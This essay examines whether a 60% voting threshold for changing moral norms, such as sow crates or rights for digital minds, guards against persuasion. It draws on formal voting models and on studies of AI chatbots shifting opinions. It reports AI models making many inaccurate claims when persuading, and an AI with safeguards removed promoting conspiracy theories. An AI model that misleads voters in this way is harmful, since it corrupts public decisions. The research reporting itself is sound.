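Another possible reason to keep the current norm, even if it is probably not the best, is that a change might go very badly. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change might also go better than anyone expects. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses, weighted by their probability, exceed the possible gains weighted the same way. That may be true of giving digital minds the vote, but it is harder to believe of giving sows room to turn around.

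Bostrom and Ord also have a double version of the test, meant to account for transition costs and risk. In a version about pigs, a new breed of sow might grow so large that the legal minimum space becomes too tight, and parliament increases the minimum to keep the animals as comfortable as before. Years later, farmers go back to the smaller breed. Anyone who thinks parliament should not then reduce the space again has a strong reason to think that more space would have been good from the start. The test may still understate one cost, since by then farmers have already paid for the larger pens.

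Nebel replies that some preference for the status quo is rational. There can be a deeper reason to keep something that applies only because it exists, even though its existence alone isn't a reason to keep it. If Cohen is right, someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage valuable ways of life. Nebel says this only partly defends that position, because the benefits of the change may still outweigh the damage. He also accepts that keeping an unjust status quo preserves something bad.

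His argument shows that a voter who favours an existing norm need not be making a mistake. It is weaker support for a supermajority rule, because a 60% threshold protects a valuable tradition and a pointless regulation equally, while a voter can give great weight to the first and none to the second.

### Voters who don't know whether they will gain

Unbiased voters can reject a useful reform. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how this can happen when people vote in their own interests but don't know how the reform will affect them personally.

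A reform would give 60 people $200 each and cost the other 40 people $200 each. Forty of the winners know that they will win. The remaining 60 voters know only that 20 of them will win and 40 will lose, so each expects a result of

(20 × $200 − 40 × $200) ÷ 60 ≈ −$67.

All 60 vote No, and the reform fails 60 to 40. If it had taken effect anyway, 60 people would have been glad.

A higher threshold lets a smaller group of uncertain voters block a reform that would benefit most people. Suppose 59 of 100 voters know they will gain $200. Of the other 41, 20 will gain $200 and 21 will lose $200, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 41 therefore expects to lose about $5 and votes no. The reform passes under simple majority rule but fails under a 60% rule, even though it would benefit 79 of the 100 voters.

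Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 30 people would gain $300 each and 70 would lose about $67. Only ten of the winners know who they are, and the other 90 people expect to gain about $15 on average, so all 100 vote Yes. But once the reform is in force, the losers learn who they are and can repeal it. When voters reject a reform, nobody finds out who would have gained. This difference favours the status quo over time, unless a high bar for repeal keeps the losers from undoing the reform.

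Fernandez and Rodrik use the model to explain why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms and then became their firmest defenders. Ciccone, in a comment also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), shows that adaptation can produce the same change. People adjust to a new policy, for instance by moving to an industry it favours, and then may vote to keep it even if they would have opposed it had they known all the costs in advance. Uncertainty can therefore help a reform pass and last, so it doesn't always favour the status quo.

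Ciccone adds that if voters know only the overall pattern of gains and losses, and not who will gain or lose, they will approve exactly those reforms whose total gains exceed their total losses. Shared uncertainty can therefore stop a majority from approving a reform that brings them small gains but imposes large losses on a few.

These models only partly fit moral norms, because many voters, like most Floridians in the vote on pigs, have little personally at stake. But the point about learning still applies.

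### An old norm and a new one

For centuries, English common law gave a husband control of much of his wife's property, and women could not vote for the parliaments that could have changed it. The norm's long survival shows that it suited many of the men who could have changed it, but is very weak evidence that it was good for women. Families and lenders had relied on the norm, which was a reason to manage the change carefully but not to let 41 men in 100 prevent it.

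Cohen's principle doesn't help such a norm either, because it protects only things of value. Bader asks whether the principle should also work in reverse, so that people have a special reason to get rid of existing evils. He warns that they might then replace one evil with a slightly worse one, and keep doing so until things were terrible. A fairer test of the norm would be a fresh vote among everyone it governed, with no advantage for either side. Pigs can't take part in such a vote, so the long history of treating them as property gives the norm little support, whatever the threshold.

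By contrast, a norm that a country adopted last year has almost no record to support Burke's argument, and the norm it replaced may have had a long one. Some people will already have relied on the new norm, such as farmers who have just rebuilt their barns, and they would pay twice if the country changed back. But most people will have had little time to adapt.

Cohen's principle would protect the new norm as soon as it existed, and Bader shows why that is awkward. Suppose the old norm is worth 10, and being in force adds 4 to any norm's weight. The old norm then counts for 14, so a new norm worth 15 should replace it, but one worth 13 should not. If the country adopts the norm worth 13 by mistake, that norm now counts for 17, and the norm worth 15 can no longer replace it.

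A 60% threshold for repeal gives a year-old mistake the same protection as a norm that has worked well for centuries. Someone who wants a high threshold because they trust long experience should therefore make new norms easy to repeal, at least until people have lived with them for some time.

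## Can a high bar filter out persuasion? Four models

Even if an old norm deserves no special protection, a high bar would be useful for stopping proposals that win only through clever argument, provided it let sound ones through. Whether it can depends on how persuasion works. A campaign might raise a bad proposal's support by a few points, choose which evidence voters see, add fake votes to the count, or spread one mistake to most of the electorate. Simple models of these cases support different bars, and sometimes no bar helps.

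### The bar as a test

A voting threshold could sort proposals by their share of Yes votes, just as a laboratory screening blood for a disease flags every reading above a chosen cut-off.

In the earlier example, sound proposals (those better than the norm they would replace) average 65% of the vote and unsound ones average 55%. Suppose, again for illustration, that results vary around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. About two thirds of results then fall within 5 points of their average.

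| Average support for unsound proposals | Bar | Sound proposals that pass | Unsound proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 99.9% | 84% |
| 55% | 60% | 84% | 16% |
| 63% | 60% | 84% | 73% |
| 63% | 68% | 27% | 16% |
| 67% | 60% | 84% | 92% |
| 67% | 68% | 27% | 42% |

The 60% bar still works well in the second row. If skilled rhetoric lifts average support for unsound proposals to 63%, nearly three quarters of them pass. Raising the bar to 68% brings this back down to 16%, but only 27% of sound proposals then pass. Out of 50 proposals of each kind, the higher bar would stop 28 more of each than the 60% bar.

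If rhetoric raises support for unsound proposals to 65%, no bar can separate them from sound ones. If it raises their support further, winning a large majority is evidence against a proposal.

A high bar can work even when rhetoric is strong, as long as sound arguments persuade more people than unsound ones. If campaigns added 8 points to support for every proposal, sound or not, a 68% bar would work exactly as well as the 60% bar did before. But someone would have to know the increase was 8 points, and a constitution can't change its threshold each time a company releases a more persuasive model.

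The advantage of sound arguments is least reliable on new questions. Jones and colleagues found in experiments that AI advisers did better when arguing for the truth only if participants were already confident in their own answers, and few people start out confident about whether software can suffer.

Even where truth has an advantage in persuasion, it may not show up in a vote. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how far people moved in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of their study of conspiracy theories. With its safeguards removed, the AI model shifted 16% of participants by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. Arguing for a theory produced more small shifts. Votes are counted equally however far each voter has moved, so someone who goes from 49% sure to 55% sure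 counts as much as someone who goes to 95%. Both studies concern matters of fact, and moral arguments may work differently.

### A persuader who chooses the evidence

In the models so far, the campaign stays the same whatever the bar. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, study a politician who adapts to the voting rule. The politician wants a proposal to pass and chooses a public test of it, such as a pilot scheme, before the vote. The politician can't falsify the result but chooses what the test can reveal.

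Their example has three voters, A, B and C, and three equally likely states of the world. The status quo gives everyone 0, and the proposal gives these payoffs:

| Voter | State *a* | State *b* | State *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

With no test, each voter expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 from the proposal, so all three vote No. If a test revealed the true state, the two losers would outvote the winner. But the politician can order a test that only rules out one of the two false states, picked at random. If it rules out *c*, A and B each see an even chance of winning and expect

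½ × 1.1 − ½ × 1 = +0.05.

They vote Yes and outvote C. The same happens whichever state the test rules out, so the proposal always passes under simple majority rule. Each voter's expected payoff before the test is therefore −0.3. All three would be better off without the test, even though nobody has lied to them.

Under unanimity the trick fails. A voter who gives probability *q* to their own winning state votes Yes only if 1.1*q* − (1 − *q*) is at least 0, so *q* must be at least 1/2.1, or about 48%. Three voters can't each give 48% to a different state, because the total would exceed 100%. The proposal therefore fails whatever the test shows, and everyone gets 0.

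A 60% rule would not have helped, because two of three voters make up 67%. The same is true of a large electorate of three equal blocs with these payoffs. To stop this kind of persuasion, the bar has to be higher than the largest coalition a persuader can build with selective evidence.

Alonso and Câmara also prove some general results about bodies with an odd number of voters, most of whom would reject the proposal if they had no further evidence:

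- A majority of the voters do at least as well under unanimity as under simple majority rule.
- If the voters agree about which facts would count in the proposal's favour, a majority of them do at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority rule.
- If they would also agree on the verdict once they knew all the facts, every voter does at least as well each time the bar rises, all the way to unanimity.

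The reason is that a politician who needs more votes has to convince more doubtful people, and that takes better evidence. A formula for the best public test, from Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a proposal has a 20% chance of being good. If we line up 100 voters from the easiest to convince to the hardest, the 51st wants to be 50% sure that the proposal is good, and the 60th wants to be 80% sure. The politician's best test always gives a good proposal a favourable result. It also favours some bad ones, but rarely enough that the deciding voter still says Yes. If that voter wants to be sure to degree *q*, the chance that a bad proposal gets a favourable result is

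0.2(1 − *q*) ÷ 0.8*q*.

A bad proposal has a 25% chance of passing when the 51st voter decides and about a 6% chance when the 60th does. Out of 100 proposals, 20 good and 80 bad, both rules would pass all the good ones, but simple majority rule would also pass 20 bad ones, while a 60% rule would pass only 5.

The 60% rule does much better here than in the screening model, because raising the bar blocks no good proposals. But this result requires the 60th voter to be open to evidence. If 41 voters would say No whatever the test showed, as people who own digital minds might, the politician could never win and all 20 good proposals would fail too. Alonso and Câmara call this a trade-off between control and information. When voters agree about what counts in a proposal's favour but not about whether it should pass, each has a preferred threshold and thinks a higher one would reject too many proposals.

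The voters in this model are also ideal reasoners. They start with the same beliefs, know exactly how the politician designed the test and update by Bayes' rule. By contrast, someone who can't find the flaw in an AI-written argument doesn't know how often such arguments mislead. With voters like that, a campaign that needs 60% of the vote rather than 51% may invest in more persuasive writing instead of better evidence.

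The model also has only one persuader, who wants change. Alonso and Câmara note in their *On-Line Appendix* that the same model fits a persuader who prefers the status quo if the labels are swapped. This persuader needs to convince only a blocking minority, which shrinks as the bar for change rises. A high bar therefore requires better evidence from reformers but lets defenders of the old norm succeed with worse evidence.

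Alonso and Câmara suggest setting the threshold by topic, where people know which outcome the persuader favors. For example, prosecutors usually want convictions more than jurors do, so a high bar for conviction leads them to present better evidence. This is harder to apply to digital minds, because nobody can be as sure which side will run the better campaign.

Voters might do better still if they kept simple majority rule but refused to pass anything without complete evidence. Alonso and Câmara doubt they would stick to this. After a favorable result from an incomplete test, most voters would want to pass the proposal, and the minority would find it hard to prove in court that the evidence was incomplete. A voting threshold is easier to enforce. Alternatively, an independent body could choose and publish the tests, so that the persuader no longer controlled what voters could learn.

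### When each voter gets a different message

The politician in that model speaks to everyone at once, but an AI system can hold a separate conversation with each voter. Wang compares a public test with one that the persuader repeats separately for each voter, who sees only their own result. The persuader never does better with private tests, however high the bar is, because careful voters consider what it would show about the others' evidence if their own vote decided the outcome. Voters do at least as well with private tests if the deciding voter is no harder to convince than the others are on average.

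Wang's private results are independent of one another. A persuader who coordinates them can do far more, according to Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*. In their model of a large election, the persuader can bring about any outcome, including the opposite of what informed voters would choose. The plan for reversing the right result works like this:

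1. Almost always, the persuader tells every voter the truth about whether the proposal is good. On rare occasions, almost everyone gets an empty message and a few people get the opposite of the truth. The voters know about this plan.
2. A voter whose message is "good" reasons that their vote matters only if the result is close.
3. Close results are much more likely when most people have learned nothing, so the voter concludes that they are probably one of the few with a false message, and votes No.
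4. Nearly always, everyone has in fact received the truth, so nearly everyone whose vote depends on the facts votes against it.

The same plan works under a supermajority rule, and the persuader doesn't need to know the threshold. It fails only if enough people would vote the same way regardless of the facts to decide the result by themselves.

This shows that a higher bar does not protect against persuasion in general, though the danger may be unlikely in practice. The same messages also allow a second equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, in which the voters reach the right answer. The equilibrium in which the persuader succeeds requires voters to reason about close elections, as probably few Floridians did when they voted on sow crates. Heese and Lauermann reply with an example of 199 voters in which the persuader still almost always succeeds, even though 40% of the voters take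 their messages at face value.

*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova 2025) models something closer to ordinary campaigning, in which the campaigner can leave things out but can't lie. Outcomes lie on a line from −1 to 1, with the status quo at 0. Left voters' ideal outcome is −0.2, right voters' is 0.4, and the campaigner needs both groups to win. If everyone has the same information, at least one group always prefers the status quo, so the campaigner can't win. But the campaigner can send each group a different message. If the proposal would lead to 0.1, the campaigner can truthfully tell left voters that the outcome will be between −0.4 and 0.2, and right voters that it will be between −0.4 and 0.8. Each message is just favorable enough to win its audience. If every outcome is equally likely beforehand, targeting raises the campaigner's chance of winning from zero to 30%.

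A high bar can help here. Titova proves that targeted messages can't win if every winning coalition must include someone who wants exactly the status quo. Suppose 45 of 100 voters do, while 30 are on the left and 25 on the right. Targeting could win over the other 55, which is enough under simple majority rule but not under a 60% rule. But if all 55 were on the left, the 60% rule would block a change that a majority really wanted. Titova proposes publishing every political advertisement, which exposes the double message without blocking a real majority.

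Private messages are less useful to a persuader whom voters have no reason to believe. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) models a proposer who privately learns about a project's merits and can't promise to report them honestly. In private, the proposer would send each voter whatever message worked best on them, so a sensible voter learns from it only that the proposer wants the project. Public messages are therefore at least as useful to the proposer, however many votes the project needs.

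### Fake voters

In some online votes, one person can register many accounts. Computer scientists call the fake ones sybils. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, work out how high a bar must be to stop sybils from changing the status quo against genuine voters' wishes.

Let *s* be the share of votes that are fake. In the worst case for the status quo, all the fake voters say Yes. A proposal that exactly half of the genuine voters support then gets

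*s* + ½(1 − *s*) = ½ + *s*/2

of the vote. If a proposal must win more than this, it can pass only with the support of a genuine majority. Any lower bar would let the fake votes carry a proposal that most genuine voters oppose.

The fake voters might all say No instead. If a share *g* of the genuine voters say Yes, the proposal gets *g*(1 − *s*) of the vote, and it passes only if

*g* > ½ + *s*/(1 − *s*).

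| Fake share of the vote | Bar | Genuine support needed if all fake voters say No |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One third | 66.7% | more than 100% |

Once a third of the votes are fake, the fake voters can block a change that every genuine voter wants. Below that share, genuine voters can still pass a change if enough of them agree.

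Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating *s* by checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error. For example, if 40 accounts in a sample of 400 were fake, the true share would probably be no more than 13%, and the bar would need to be 56.5%. This is the only one of the four models that sets a threshold from something people can measure directly.

The formula assumes that all genuine voters take part. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*. In their example, three genuine voters all prefer the status quo, but two of them stay at home, so two fake voters win by two votes to one. Low turnout gives fake accounts a larger share of the vote. If 10 of 100 accounts are fake and only half of the genuine voters take part, the fakes cast 10 of 55 votes, or 18%, and the bar needs to be 59% instead of 55%.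 Even then, it protects only the majority of the genuine voters who took part.

Meir and colleagues describe their rule as adding imaginary votes for the status quo. With one imaginary No for each fake vote, simple majority rule gives the same results as the raised bar. A 60% rule is almost the same as adding 20 No votes to every 100 that people cast. The 60% rule makes sense if 20 of those 100 votes are fake, but otherwise it needs another justification.

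### Is a persuaded citizen like a fake voter?

Someone who fears AI persuasion could use this argument. If a campaign has tricked 10% of voters into voting Yes, whoever runs it controls those votes much as if they came from fake accounts. Treating those votes as fake would set the bar at 55%.

But a persuaded citizen, unlike a fake voter, had an opinion before the campaign. If the aim is to restore the result the vote would have had without the campaign, the right bar depends on how the persuaded people would have voted. The bar should be 60% if the campaign moved 10% of voters from No to Yes, and 40% if it moved them from Yes to No. The aim of undoing persuasion therefore supports a high bar only when persuasion has mostly helped the side that wants change.

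Shahaf and colleagues deliberately favour the status quo, mainly to stop fake voters from forcing a change. Even in their own setting, this makes it harder for genuine voters to pass one. With 10% fake votes, all of them No, a change needs the support of 56% of genuine voters under simple majority rule but 61% under the raised bar. An online community may accept that because it can usually try again later, but it is harder to accept if the status quo lets people delete minds that can suffer.

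The share of tricked voters is also much harder to measure. An investigator can find out whether an account belongs to a real person without taking a view on the proposal. But to find out whether a real person has been misled, the investigator has to decide whether the argument that convinced them was sound, which is what the voters disagree about. If an official body could settle the question, it could publish its reasons before the vote and let people change their minds.

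Finally, removing a fake vote takes nothing from anyone with a right to vote, whereas discounting a citizen's vote because a chatbot helped form it does. People have always formed their views with help from preachers, newspapers and relatives, who were sometimes wrong, and they kept their votes. The model is a good reason to raise the bar in an online poll full of fake accounts, although checking who is voting would be better. It doesn't justify a higher bar in a referendum where officials have already checked that each voter is real.

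### One source for many voters

A large majority can also mislead when most of its members have made the same mistake. In Condorcet's model, the right option's share of a large vote is very close to the voters' average competence. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, use this result to infer competence from the vote share. If a proposal wins 60% to 40%, average competence must be about 0.6, in which case the majority is almost certainly right, or about 0.4, in which case it is almost certainly wrong, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

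Goodin and Estlund suggest that people who trust their fellow citizens have a reason to find large majorities more convincing. It is easy to believe that a 50.1% majority is wrong, because voters need only be slightly worse than chance, but harder to believe that a 70% majority is wrong, because the average voter would have to be right only 30% of the time. This gives defenders of a percentage threshold an argument that the Condorcet odds formula did not, since that formula depends on the margin of votes.

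The argument depends heavily on that trust. Suppose that a proposal is equally likely to be right or wrong before the vote. One observer expects average competence to be around 55% on such questions, and another, who fears a misleading campaign, expects 45%. Both are unsure, with a standard deviation of 10 points. After the vote, they should give the proposal these chances of being right:

| Yes vote | Observer who expects 55% competence | Observer who expects 45% competence |
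|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 48% |
| 54% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 73% | 27% |
| 70% | 88% | 12% |

The worried observer has the most reason to want protection from persuasion, but should trust a proposal less as its support grows. A higher bar would then select for the campaigns that misled the most people.

Goodin and Estlund warn of a "common mode failure", in which voters all rely on the same misleading source. They cite the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military force in Vietnam and passed the US Senate with about 98% of the vote. It is hard to believe that senators are right 98% of the time on such questions, or only 2% of the time. They think the senators most likely all relied on President Johnson's fabrications. No bar short of unanimity would have stopped the resolution, and the 98% vote was little better as evidence than the president's word alone.

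A high bar can correct for a shared source of advice only if few enough voters follow that source. Suppose that some voters do whatever one AI system recommends, while the rest judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time. The system wrongly recommends Yes to a bad proposal. If a quarter of the voters follow the system, the proposal gets 25% of the vote from them and 30% from the others. This total of 55% passes under simple majority rule but fails under a 60% rule. If half the voters follow the system, the proposal gets 70% and passes under both. On these numbers, the 60% rule changes the result only when the system's followers are between a sixth and a third of the electorate.

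The system might also wrongly recommend No. If just a tenth of voters followed it, a good proposal would get 54%, which is enough under simple majority rule but not under a 60% rule. So if the vote on digital minds ended at 54%, persuasion could also be why it fell short of 60%.

Once most voters follow the same source, the size of the majority mainly reflects how many people the source reached. When 80% of voters follow the system, a proposal it recommends gets 92% of the vote if it is good and 88% if it is bad. Nearly all the evidence about the proposal itself comes from the 20% who judged for themselves.

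Goodin and Estlund recommend looking at how different groups voted. Their example is a 90% to 10% vote on a racially charged question in an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black. The split probably reflects race rather than good judgment. In the referendum on digital minds, researchers could survey people who had discussed the question with the AI system and people who hadn't. If the groups were equally large, and 90% of the first and 40% of the second voted Yes, the proposal would get 65% and clear a 60% bar, even though most people who hadn't discussed it with the system voted No. The first group might have known more about the subject to begin with, or learned something true from the conversations, so the gap would be a reason to re-examine the arguments before the law took effect.

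## How far AI conversation moves moral opinion, compared with a 60% bar

Whether a 60% bar stops persuasion depends on how many points of support a campaign can add or remove. Researchers have measured this by recording people's opinions before and after they talk to an AI system. Most of these studies are about politics, and only a few are about morals. All the participants had agreed to have the conversation.

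### Moral judgments

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from unbreakable rules, such as one against deliberately sacrificing a person, and the other argued for whatever produces the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall result, and in the other half a similar act does not. Comparing a person's answers to the two halves gives separate scores for rule-based and outcome-based thinking. One unit on either score is roughly one standard deviation among participants.

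| Chatbot | Score for its own principle before | Right after | Two weeks later | Share of the shift left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 72% |
| Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 81% |

A shift of this size would take someone from the middle of the group to about its top fifth. Each chatbot raised only the score for its own principle, so practice with the dilemmas can't explain the result. But each participant exchanged about 49 messages with the chatbot, far more than a campaign could expect from most voters. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

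In the second experiment, after the dilemmas, 274 Americans imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including abortion rights, assisted dying, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots hadn't discussed any of these. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by making people think more in terms of rules, lowered their intention to vote for each of the 11 policies by 0.22 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot had no clear effect of this kind.

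Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in rules would rather let a harm continue than take part in causing one, so they prefer the status quo. If that is right, a popular chatbot could strengthen the status quo without mentioning a proposal, and a 60% rule would strengthen it further. But every policy on the list was new, and many involve killing or coercion, which a rule-based thinker might oppose even if they were already law. Asking people about repealing such policies would help separate the two explanations. The estimates also cover only the part of the effect that comes through the change in moral thinking, and the researchers didn't check whether it lasted.

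Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried much shorter conversations. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight everyday wrongs, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each of four acts, they spent five minutes discussing it with a chatbot instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

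Among the 47 people who answered again two weeks later, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 by the follow-up. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, but only 26 people had given any.

The sample is small, and regression to the mean could explain some of the change. Someone who gives an unusually high rating one day will tend to give a lower one the next time, because part of the first rating was chance, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would drift anyway. Teng and colleagues found no significant change in ratings immediately after a neutral chat, so the immediate effect is probably real. Two weeks later, however, the high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen too, while those that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting persuasion, but the gap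 between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings had narrowed, so at least some of the "lasting" change would have happened without the chatbot.

It is also possible that thinking about a teacher with a ruler for five minutes makes people more moderate, whoever they discuss it with. A neutral conversation about the same act would have tested this better than one about cats.

Participants also rated how much punishment each act deserved, which matters for law because legal norms come with penalties. The chatbot's small overall effect on these ratings had disappeared after two weeks, although the people the chatbot had pushed to be stricter wanted somewhat more punishment by then. People can apparently come to judge an act more harshly without wanting the law to punish it much more.

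### A ballot question and three elections

The experiment most like the referendum on digital minds concerned a real ballot question: whether Massachusetts should legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked 501 people to rate their position from 0 (strongly No) to 100 (strongly Yes) before and after a conversation with an AI system.

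| Position before | Comparison | Difference in support afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | AI arguing for Yes, against a control conversation | +14.8 points |
| 20 to 80 | AI arguing for Yes, against AI arguing for No | +22.7 points |
| Above 80 | AI arguing for No, against a control conversation | −5.6 points |

The 22.7 points in the middle row are the gap between two opposing campaigns. If the two were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points.

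The same researchers found smaller effects in national elections. The gap between opposing AI systems was 2.9 points among 2,306 Americans choosing between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. Most Americans had presumably already made up their minds about Trump. Fewer had firm views on psychedelics, and fewer still can have them on digital minds, so the Massachusetts figure may be the better guide to a referendum on digital minds.

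Opponents in Massachusetts moved further than supporters did, but the margins of error overlap. If the difference is real, it might mean that arguing for change is easier than arguing against it, which would strengthen the case for a high bar. On another question, the arguments against change could have the advantage.

### Facts, falsehoods and tailored messages

The largest experiments appear in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the model moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.1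 points among people who initially disagreed.

The models persuaded people mostly by supplying information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model to give facts and evidence worked better than the other seven instructions. One of those was moral reframing, which means fitting an argument to the listener's moral values. It worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

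The facts were often wrong, though. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. It's likelier that a larger number of claims persuades people, and that models make more mistakes when they make many.

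A 60% bar may not favour sound arguments, because the campaign that makes the most claims could clear it whether or not those claims are true. Fact-checkers could correct some of the false ones. It is easy enough to check how often sows in crates develop sores, but hard to check whether a program suffers when its owner deletes it.

Tailoring arguments to each person added little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues put the gain from tailoring at 0.4 points. Unlike Argyle and colleagues, they found that interaction helped, with conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. So a campaign might gain more from engaging voters in conversation than from tailoring arguments to them. These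 results don't rule out the danger in the formal models, where a campaigner tells different groups different things about the same proposal.

### From points on a scale to votes

A shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale doesn't mean that 10 voters in 100 have changed sides. By Lin and colleagues' estimates, an opponent of the psychedelics measure who started at 10 would move to about 25 after talking to the AI system that argued for Yes, but would presumably still vote No. In the published reviews of the paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee made the similar point that a supporter who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded almost nothing.

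The number of votes that change depends on how many people are near the middle. Suppose a conversation raises everyone's support by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people above 50 vote Yes. If 100 voters are spread evenly along the scale, the 10 who were between 40 and 50 change sides. The number would be only three if opinion is polarised and three voters are in that range, or 25 if few people have thought about the question and 25 voters are there.

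Lin and colleagues also asked people how they intended to vote in the national elections, both before the conversation and minutes after it. In the United States, the share who said they would vote for the candidate the AI system favoured rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada the gains were larger, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre when the system was free to use facts.

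In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions, including one to end the suffering of mother pigs. Signing a petition is closer to voting than stating an opinion is, and to do it people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation.

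The methods that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, though with so few combinations the researchers could have missed a modest link. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among those who already did. Much of the effect on signing was therefore mobilisation, or getting people to act on views they already held.

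A petition differs from a referendum in one important way, because nobody can sign against it. In a referendum, opponents can mobilise too.

### Passing a law and blocking one

Suppose a campaign converts a net 10 in every 100 voters it reaches. That is more than Lin and colleagues found for stated votes in the United States or Canada, but it may not be too high for a new question. To add 2 points of support, the campaign must reach 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20% of voters. The table gives the share of voters a lone campaign would have to reach to change the result, though in some cases it would need slightly more.

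| Support before the campaign | To pass under simple majority rule | To pass under a 60% rule | To block under simple majority rule | To block under a 60% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 20% | impossible | already fails | already fails |
| 54% | already passes | 60% | 40% | already fails |
| 58% | already passes | 20% | 80% | already fails |
| 62% | already passes | already passes | impossible | 20% |
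| 66% | already passes | already passes | impossible | 60% |

A campaign that starts with 48% support can win a simple majority by reaching just over a fifth of voters. Reaching every voter would raise its support only to 58%, short of a 60% bar. Supporters of a high bar want this result. But if a proposal starts with 62% support, its opponents can defeat it under the 60% rule by reaching about a fifth of voters, while under simple majority rule they couldn't defeat it even by reaching everyone.

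At this conversion rate, a lone campaign can change the result under simple majority rule if support starts between about 40% and 60%, and under a 60% rule if it starts between about 50% and 70%. The higher bar shifts this range but doesn't narrow it. A 60% rule will therefore make persuasion matter less if most new moral proposals start a little below half, but more if most start in the low sixties. This is true whether or not the campaign's arguments are sound.

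The "impossible" entries assume that a campaign converts a net 10 in every 100 voters it reaches. At 15 in 100, a campaign that reached 80% of voters could raise support for a proposal from 48% to 60%. The conversion rate may not stay at 10, since Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that changes in training alone made one version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than another.

Mobilising voters produces the same imbalance without changing anyone's mind. If 48 of 100 citizens support a law and only half of each side votes, the law fails by 24 to 26. Under simple majority rule, its supporters could win by getting three more of their own people to vote. Under a 60% rule, they would need 15 of the 24 who stayed at home. If 62 citizens support the law instead, the vote is 31 to 19. Opponents would then need 12 more voters to block it under simple majority rule, but only two under a 60%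 rule.

A fifth of the voters in Florida's 2002 vote on pigs was about 950,000 people, and talking to each for nine minutes would take about 143,000 hours. AI systems could hold all those conversations at once, but it would be hard to get nearly a million people to spend nine minutes discussing sow crates. Participants in the British experiments talked for that long because the researchers paid them, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues warn that such engagement may be hard to achieve elsewhere. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may also be unusually open to persuasion, or unusually settled in their views.

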